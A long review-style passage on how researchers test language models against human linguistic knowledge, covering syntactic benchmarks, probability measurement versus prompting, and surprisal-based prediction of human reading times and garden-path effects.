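Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, criticize SyntaxGym for having only about 20 to 40 items per pattern, which means it can miss small improvements. In a suite of 20 items, each one accounts for 5 percentage points of the score.

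They also criticize the filler-gap items. One suite requires "the businessman" to be more surprising after "You remember who" than after "You remember that". But "You remember who the businessman" could still continue grammatically, for instance with "met", so a model that reads from left to right has not yet reached an error. The item is a reasonable test of expectations, since a new subject is less likely after "who", but a weak test of whether a model recognizes an ungrammatical sentence. This may partly explain why GPT-2 passed only 50% of the items in the subject-gap suite, compared with 96% for object gaps.

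Kumon and Yanaka's main experiment bears on whether models use one mechanism for different filler-gap constructions, as Boguraev and colleagues had found. Like Boguraev and colleagues, they copied activity from one sentence into another, but they copied the activity of whole network components, without first searching for a direction. In all seven constructions, a Pythia model with a billion parameters relied heavily on the same few attention heads, which carry information between words. Strengthening three of these heads improved accuracy on most of the BLiMP filler-gap patterns where there was room for improvement. It also helped with agreement across intervening phrases, so the heads may track sentence structure more generally.

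They found no shared mechanism for "any" and "ever" across eight constructions. The method Boguraev and colleagues had used to search for a direction also worked poorly on sentences with new vocabulary and templates. The earlier conclusion about filler-gap constructions therefore has independent support, but the method behind it looks less reliable.

Several newer benchmarks extend BLiMP's format to other languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) has over 128,000 pairs in 101 languages, all testing subject-verb agreement. It is already easy for European languages, since models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8%, as *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) notes. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words such as "ever", and is harder in some languages. In Icelandic, six models averaged 66.7% on it, against 86.4% on MultiBLiMP. EuroLLM 9B scored 6.4% and Gemma 27B scored 93.6%. There are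 only 47 Icelandic pairs, but a score of 6.4% still means that EuroLLM almost always preferred the wrong sentence.

Researchers have also studied how models learn from small amounts of text. In the BabyLM challenge, whose 2023 findings Wilcox co-wrote, participants train models on about as much language as a child might encounter. Kumon and Yanaka cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which models trained on child-language data struggled to generalize across filler-gap constructions.

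Members of Levy's group also extended their own methods. Qian worked with Yiwen Wang, Hu and Levy on controlled tests of Mandarin in 2021. Gauthier contributed to a 2023 study by Koustuv Sinha and colleagues that showed a model's acceptability scores can change with the text before the test sentence. Most benchmarks present each sentence alone, so their scores may not hold for sentences in context.

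### Asking the model

All these tests measure probabilities directly. Once models could answer questions, many researchers began to ask them about grammar instead. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) call this metalinguistic prompting and compare it with direct measurement on four tasks.

| Task | Example | Material |
|---|---|---|
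| Predict a word | A butterfly is a flying insect with four large ___ | 606 sentences |
| Choose between two words | The archer released the arrow / interview | 395 pairs |
| Judge one sentence | Is "Every child have studied" good English? | 735 pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP |
| Compare two sentences | Which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied"? | The same 735 pairs |

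For each task, they used the direct method and three prompts: a simple question, an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that put more words between the sentence and the answer. The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. For every model that performed above chance, prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts that showed one. A model's answers agreed less with its own probabilities as the task and prompt became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

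One exception was a small Mandarin experiment using the 2021 sentences, in which GPT-3.5 chose the better sentence 60% of the time by direct measurement and 80% of the time with prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model designed mainly for English may score an isolated Chinese sentence badly, and that the extra Chinese in the prompt helped. Probabilities, like prompts, can therefore underestimate a model's knowledge. The direct measurement was also only an approximation for Flan-T5. That model learned to fill in blanks, so Hu and Levy hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities.

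When a model fails a prompt about grammaticality, that is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the grammar, because it also has to interpret the question, including the word "grammatical", and answer in the right form. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model that has never seen the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English perfectly and still be unable to answer.

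The linguist Roni Katzir disagrees. People make slips that they can correct with more time, but a language model's output follows entirely from its design, its training and the text it is given, so Katzir attributes its errors to its competence, meaning its underlying knowledge. Hu and Levy reply that competence could mean the information in the probabilities a model gives to sentences, and performance could mean what it does when prompted. This is partly a matter of definition, since a model's answer to a prompt also comes from its next-word probabilities. But if the probabilities reflect a distinction that the answers don't, the model must have learned something about it.

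Researchers can make this comparison only if they can see a model's probabilities. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide those models' probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also removed the option to get the probability of any chosen word from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Outsiders can now test many commercial models only by prompting them.

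### The dispute with Dentella and colleagues

Later in 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. They concluded that the models were biased towards "yes" and could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, wrote a matching sentence for each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities that models gave to each pair. The models were right all or nearly all the time on every construction except center embedding, where people scored only 47.1%. The models' preferences also correlated with human judgments of individual sentences, with a magnitude of about 0.7. Some answers that Dentella and colleagues marked wrong were debatable. For example, 43% of their human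 participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work".

Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that the comparison was unfair because people can judge one sentence by itself, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from them. This objection does not apply to the reply's second experiment. In the original study, people pressed one of two keys while models answered freely. When Hu and her co-authors gave models the same prompt as the people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people, even by the original marking criteria. Two older models stayed near chance, so Dentella and colleagues had found a real weakness in prompted answers, but newer models had largely overcome it.

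*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise concludes that the original negative results need strong qualification. But the critics maintain in *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) that larger models still do not comprehend language as people do.

### Probability and grammaticality

The objection about single sentences led Hu, Wilcox, Siyuan Song, Kyle Mahowald and Levy to work out in 2025 why comparing pairs should work at all. They assume that a speaker first has a message and then usually expresses it grammatically, but occasionally makes an error. In terms of surprisal, this gives approximately:

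surprisal(grammatical sentence) ≈ surprisal(message)

surprisal(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ surprisal(message) + cost of the error

Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves the cost of the error. Suppose that an error costs 10 bits:

| Message | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Common | The dog barks: 20 bits | The dog bark: 30 bits |
| Rare | The walrus sneezes: 40 bits | The walrus sneeze: 50 bits |

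In both rows, the grammatical sentence is 10 bits less surprising than the ungrammatical one. But "The dog bark" is also 10 bits less surprising than "The walrus sneezes", so no single cutoff can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The same problem occurs in real models. GPT-2 assigns a higher surprisal to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

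Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated. Where people saw a bigger difference in acceptability, models tended to show a bigger difference in probability. The theory also predicts that this match weakens when the two sentences differ more in meaning. It did in English, but not clearly in Chinese.

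They then mixed all the English sentences together and tried five ways of scoring them, including corrections for length and word frequency. With the best method, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time (an AUC of no more than 0.75). On matched pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time. The theory might suggest a larger gap, though the pair test used raw, uncorrected probabilities.

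Poor separation therefore does not show that a model lacks grammar. But the theory does not explain how people can tell that an improbable sentence is grammatical without comparing it to a matched sentence, an ability that Leivada, Günther and Dentella say language models lack. Hu and her co-authors also find it puzzling that models almost always write grammatical sentences when their probabilities separate grammatical and ungrammatical sentences so poorly.

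### Whether prompts have caught up

Prompting has improved since 2023. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on about 1,000 pairs. Prompting was more accurate than direct measurement for models with at least 70 billion parameters, but still less accurate for smaller ones. Hu and Levy's finding that probabilities usually give the higher score no longer holds for large models.

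The two methods still give different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A large model can do well on both but get different sentences wrong with each.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reveal its own probabilities. If so, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a near-copy, such as the same design trained from a different random start. But a model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models about as well as its own, both for grammar and for simple word prediction, even among the largest models.

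Most of these models date from 2024. The experiment requires access to probabilities, so outsiders cannot repeat it on most of the leading commercial models of 2026.

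## Predicting human reading times

Grammar tests check whether a model's probabilities follow a grammatical rule. Surprisal theory predicts that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal, so a model's probabilities can also be compared with human reading times. Psychologists measure these times by tracking readers' eye movements or through self-paced reading, in which readers press a key to reveal each word.

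Two of Levy's earlier students at the University of California, San Diego, Nathaniel Smith and Klinton Bicknell, helped establish the link between language models' word probabilities and human reading times. Smith and Levy (2013) took word probabilities from a 3-gram model and found that reading time rose linearly with surprisal across several orders of magnitude in probability. A fall in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 should therefore slow a reader about as much as a fall from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000, since each adds one bit of surprisal. Adam Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) then found that the lower a model's perplexity, the better its surprisals predicted reading times.

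### Measuring the fit

*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to over two dozen models. Levy wrote it with all of the five researchers except Futrell. They used most of the model types from the study that introduced the SG score and trained them on the same news text.

They first fitted a baseline regression that predicted each word's average reading time from its length and frequency. Long and rare words take longer to read in any context, so a model should get no credit for predicting that. They then fitted a second regression that also included the word's surprisal. Because a difficult word often slows the reading of the words after it, each regression also included the same predictors for the previous word, or the previous three for self-paced reading. They compared how well the two regressions predicted held-out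 reading times, repeating the process ten times with a different tenth of the data held out each time.

A model's psychometric predictive power is the average gain in log-likelihood per word from adding its surprisal to the baseline regression. Suppose readers spend 340 milliseconds (ms) on a word, the baseline predicts 300 ms, and adding surprisal raises the prediction to 320 ms. If the errors of both regressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 ms, the log-likelihood of the observed time rises by (40² − 20²) / (2 × 50²) = 0.24.

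The reading times came from three collections:

| Corpus | Text | Readers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | Newspaper editorials | 10 | Eye tracking |
| Brown | Passages of American English | 35 | Self-paced reading |
| Natural Stories | Ten stories with many rare constructions | 181 | Self-paced reading |

Models with lower perplexity generally predicted reading times better, although the trend was not quite significant among models trained on the largest dataset (p = 0.07). The n-gram models predicted reading times better than expected from their perplexity. When trained on small datasets, they had twice the perplexity of the neural models but predicted the Dundee eye movements better.

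When Wilcox and colleagues controlled for perplexity, a model's SG score did not significantly improve predictions of reading times on any of the three corpora. Stefan Frank and Rens Bod had found in 2011 that models without phrase structure predicted reading times best, and Victoria Fossum and Levy had replied in 2012 that perplexity mattered, not structure. The 2020 results mostly support Fossum and Levy. They don't show that readers ignore grammar, since ordinary text contains few of the constructions that the SG suites test, and a comparison of two dozen models could easily miss a small effect.

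Most of this evidence came from native speakers of English. In 2023, Wilcox and colleagues found the same straight-line relationship between surprisal and reading time in eleven languages from five families. Reading times also depended on contextual entropy, the surprisal a reader should expect on average before seeing the word.

A straight line relating reading time to surprisal currently has the stronger support, but the shape of the curve remains in dispute, as Wilcox, Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Bigger is not always better*. Cory Shain and colleagues, including Levy, supported the straight line in a large study published in 2024. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) had argued that reading time follows probability itself, in which case a fall from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000 should make almost no difference. The two views differ most for improbable words, for which language models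 can give reliable probabilities but the traditional method, asking people to guess the next word, can't. Shain and colleagues found that the models' surprisals predicted reading times better than human guesses did.

### Why better models began to fit worse

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, reversed the earlier finding that models with lower perplexity fit reading times better. Among the thirteen pretrained Transformers they tested, larger models had lower perplexity but predicted reading times less well. The larger models' surprisals were too low for names, so the regressions predicted too little reading time for names and, to compensate, too much for words such as modals and conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suspected that these models had memorized sequences from their training text.

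Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, then located the turning point using eight Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and saved copies during training. For most of the models, the fit to both self-paced reading and eye movements peaked after about two billion tokens. Model size made no systematic difference at that point, but by the end of training, each step up in size brought a worse fit.

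This largely explains the conflict with the 2020 study, whose models were trained on at most 42 million tokens, about a fiftieth of the amount at the peak. The position of the peak is uncertain because Oh and Schuler left word frequency out of their baseline, and they note that including it might move the peak.

Wilcox and colleagues (2025) use the reversal to argue for training models on about as much text as a person encounters. Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, whereas a child encounters about 100 million words by age twelve. A model trained on so much text may predict rare words better than any person could, and so underestimate how long people take to read them. Oh and Linzen (2026) add that models also have a near-perfect short-term memory of the preceding text, which people lack.

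The case against enormous datasets is strong, but the best fit to reading times still came at about two billion tokens, more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Even at 7 million words a year, the top of the range that Wilcox and colleagues give, a person would need more than two centuries to encounter that much. Perhaps these models need far more text than people do to learn the same expectations.

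Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose instead that reading time mostly follows simple statistics about single words and pairs of words, and that models fit worse as their predictions move away from those statistics. They base this on how fast people read. The eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 ms, and the brain needs part of that time to plan the next eye movement. They calculate that a reader typically starts planning to leave a word no more than 450 ms after first looking at the word before it. The N400, a brain response associated with activating a word's meaning, occurs 300 to 500 ms after the reader sees the word. The reader therefore often has to move on before fully fitting the previous word into the sentence, and may have little information except which words came last.

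They tested this on the Provo corpus, which contains eye-tracking data for 55 short passages. After removing skipped words and those at the edges of sentences, they had 2,449 words. They first calculated n-gram surprisals from six text collections, the largest with trillions of tokens. Surprisals based on one or two words correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened with each increase in sequence length.

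They then followed ten Pythia models through training. At each stage, they measured how closely each model's surprisals matched the two-word surprisals and how closely they matched reading times. The two measures rose and fell together. For first-pass time, which is how long the eyes stay on a word before first leaving it, the correlation was 0.993. With data from 14 people reading a novel, a total of 43,251 words, it was 0.967. Two other families of models showed much the same pattern.

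The correlation of 0.993 is not decisive, because many things change as a model trains, and anything else that peaked at about the same time could produce a similar figure. Michaelov and Levy also used plain correlations instead of measuring how much surprisal improves predictions based on word length and frequency. Without context, a word's surprisal depends only on its frequency, so part of their result is the familiar fact that people read common words quickly. At their best, the neural models correlated slightly better with reading times than the n-grams did. Michaelov and Levy limit their claim to ordinary text and accept that people also use more distant context. They note that better language models predict some other measures of human language processing better.

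If readers rely mainly on the last few words, restricting a model's context should improve its fit to reading times. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) reported such an improvement, but Bu, Yang and colleagues, including Wilcox, did not find one in *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026). They trained small Transformers on 10 million to 2 billion tokens and tested them on six reading corpora. Models whose layers could each attend to only the last few words fitted significantly worse than ordinary Transformers in every setting. Weakening attention with distance, or according to the content of the words in between, did not significantly improve the fit.

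This counts against a simple version of the n-gram explanation. However, among these models, those with lower perplexity still fit reading times better, so they had probably not reached the point where better prediction worsens the fit. A shorter context might still help models that have passed that point.

### The size of the slowdown

A model can correctly predict which of two sentences is harder to read but be wrong about how much harder. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (Wilcox, Vani and Levy, 2021) measured this with 16 suites adapted from the SG tests. Thirty people read each item. At every step, they chose between the real next word and a distractor, and the time they took measured the word's difficulty. Where a version contained a grammatical error, the distractor was a made-up word, so the real word was still clearly the right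 choice.

Models assigned higher surprisal to the ungrammatical version about as often as people slowed down on it. To compare the sizes of the effects, Wilcox and colleagues estimated how many milliseconds each bit of a model's surprisal added to human response times, then multiplied that by the difference in surprisal between the two versions. For GPT-2, the estimate was 12 ms per bit, so a difference of 5 bits predicts a slowdown of 60 ms.

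| Model | Slowdown per bit | Average shortfall from human slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.0 ms | 95 ms |
| RNNG | 19.0 ms | 107 ms |
| Gulordava LSTM | 8.8 ms | 117 ms |
| Google LSTM | 0.5 ms | 126 ms |

GPT-2's predicted slowdowns would have to be about 4 times as large to fall within the human range on 90% of the tests, and the RNNG's about 11 times as large.

All but one of these suites concern grammatical errors. Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen had found a similar shortfall in garden-path sentences, which are difficult but grammatical. Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues confirmed it in 2024 with a much larger experiment. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) reports that surprisal predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the human slowdown in the data from Huang and colleagues.

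Huang and colleagues concluded that surprisal alone can't explain the difficulty, and that readers probably need extra time to go back and rebuild the sentence. A defender of surprisal theory can reply that the models' probabilities are wrong, and that people give "fell" in Hale's sentence a much lower probability than GPT-2 does.

Yoshida and colleagues tested whether any word probabilities could predict how much readers slow down on garden-path sentences. They trained GPT-2 further on such sentences so that its surprisals fitted human reading times, then tested it on sentences with different verbs. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% to 19% of the human slowdown, depending on the construction. Afterwards it predicted 73% to 83%. It also predicted reading times for ordinary text better, but its language modeling got somewhat worse, with perplexity on Natural Stories rising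 from 53 to 80 and accuracy on BLiMP falling from 82% to 80%.

So one set of word probabilities can account for both ordinary reading and most of the garden-path effect, but this does not show that people actually have those probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues themselves point out that hardly any result could count against surprisal theory if researchers are allowed to train a model on the kind of reading times it is meant to explain.

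People slow down more at "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". Surprisal predicts the opposite, because the first version gives more context before that word. Even after similar training on such sentences, the best model captured only 22% of the extra slowdown seen in people. The usual explanation for the slowdown is that the reader has to recall "the reporter" from further back.

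### Adding the limits of memory

Futrell had already proposed a way to bring memory into the theory. In lossy-context surprisal, which he published with Edward Gibson and Levy in 2020, difficulty depends on the context as the reader remembers it, which may differ from the words on the page:

difficulty(word) = −log₂ P(word | what the reader remembers of the context)

In "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", three nouns need three verbs, so the full context makes a third verb highly predictable. A reader who has lost track of "the mouse" expects only two verbs and is surprised by "died".

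This theory concerms memory in general, so it addresses the garden-path problem only indirectly. It could also become as flexible as the theory it amends if researchers chose whatever pattern of forgetting best fit the reading times. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that the pattern must come from independent evidence about memory, or from an analysis of the problem a reader has to solve. Michael Hahn and colleagues used the second approach in 2022. Their model can store only part of the context, and it keeps the words that help most in predicting later words.

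Several studies from 2026 develop the idea. *Syntactically-guided Information Maintenance in Sentence Comprehension* uses sentence structure, instead of a trained network, to work out which words are worth keeping in memory. It finds that unfinished dependencies slow reading after controlling for GPT-2's surprisal. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* measures how much a reader has to hold in mind for the rest of the sentence. It assumes perfect memory and proposes modeling imperfect memory as the next step. Bu and colleagues suggest that forgetting in lossy-context models should depend on the words in between, not on distance alone, but their evidence was not statistically significant.

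A more direct answer to the garden-path problem is to limit the number of structures a reader considers, which Levy's 2008 theory does not do. In 2009, Levy and two colleagues applied a particle filter to reading, a method in which the reader keeps only a small sample of the possible structures. If the right structure has dropped out of the sample before "fell" arrives, the word is far harder to process than its ordinary surprisal suggests.

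In 2021, Wilcox and colleagues named particle filters as a possible remedy. *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (2026) links particle filters to larger garden-path effects and to "digging-in", the growing difficulty of abandoning a wrong reading. Futrell and colleagues had not found this last effect in their four networks.

### Inside the model

These comparisons use a model's final output, but a Transformer computes its output in a series of layers. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) shows that the inner layers of larger models fit human data better than their final layers do. The poor fit of large models may therefore come partly from measuring only the final layer.

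Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied the full sequence of layers in 20 models. In one task, the model had to name the capital of a state or country. The capital of Illinois, for example, is Springfield, but Chicago is a tempting wrong answer. The researchers converted each layer's activity into a prediction of the next word to see which city the model favored at that layer. On such questions, a model with 13 billion parameters typically favored the larger city in its middle layers and the capital later. The smallest GPT-2 favored the wrong city throughout, and a model with 405 billion parameters favored the right one throughout.

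Hu and colleagues also recorded how long people took to answer and how often they pressed the backspace key. In many cases, adding information about how a model's computation changed across layers predicted human accuracy and effort better than using its final output alone. Larger models were not always better at this. The tasks covered facts, categories, logic and images. The study did not include reading times, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a next step.

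Gauthier and Levy modeled how the brain's electrical response to a spoken word depends on the word's surprisal and on how quickly a listener can recognize it.
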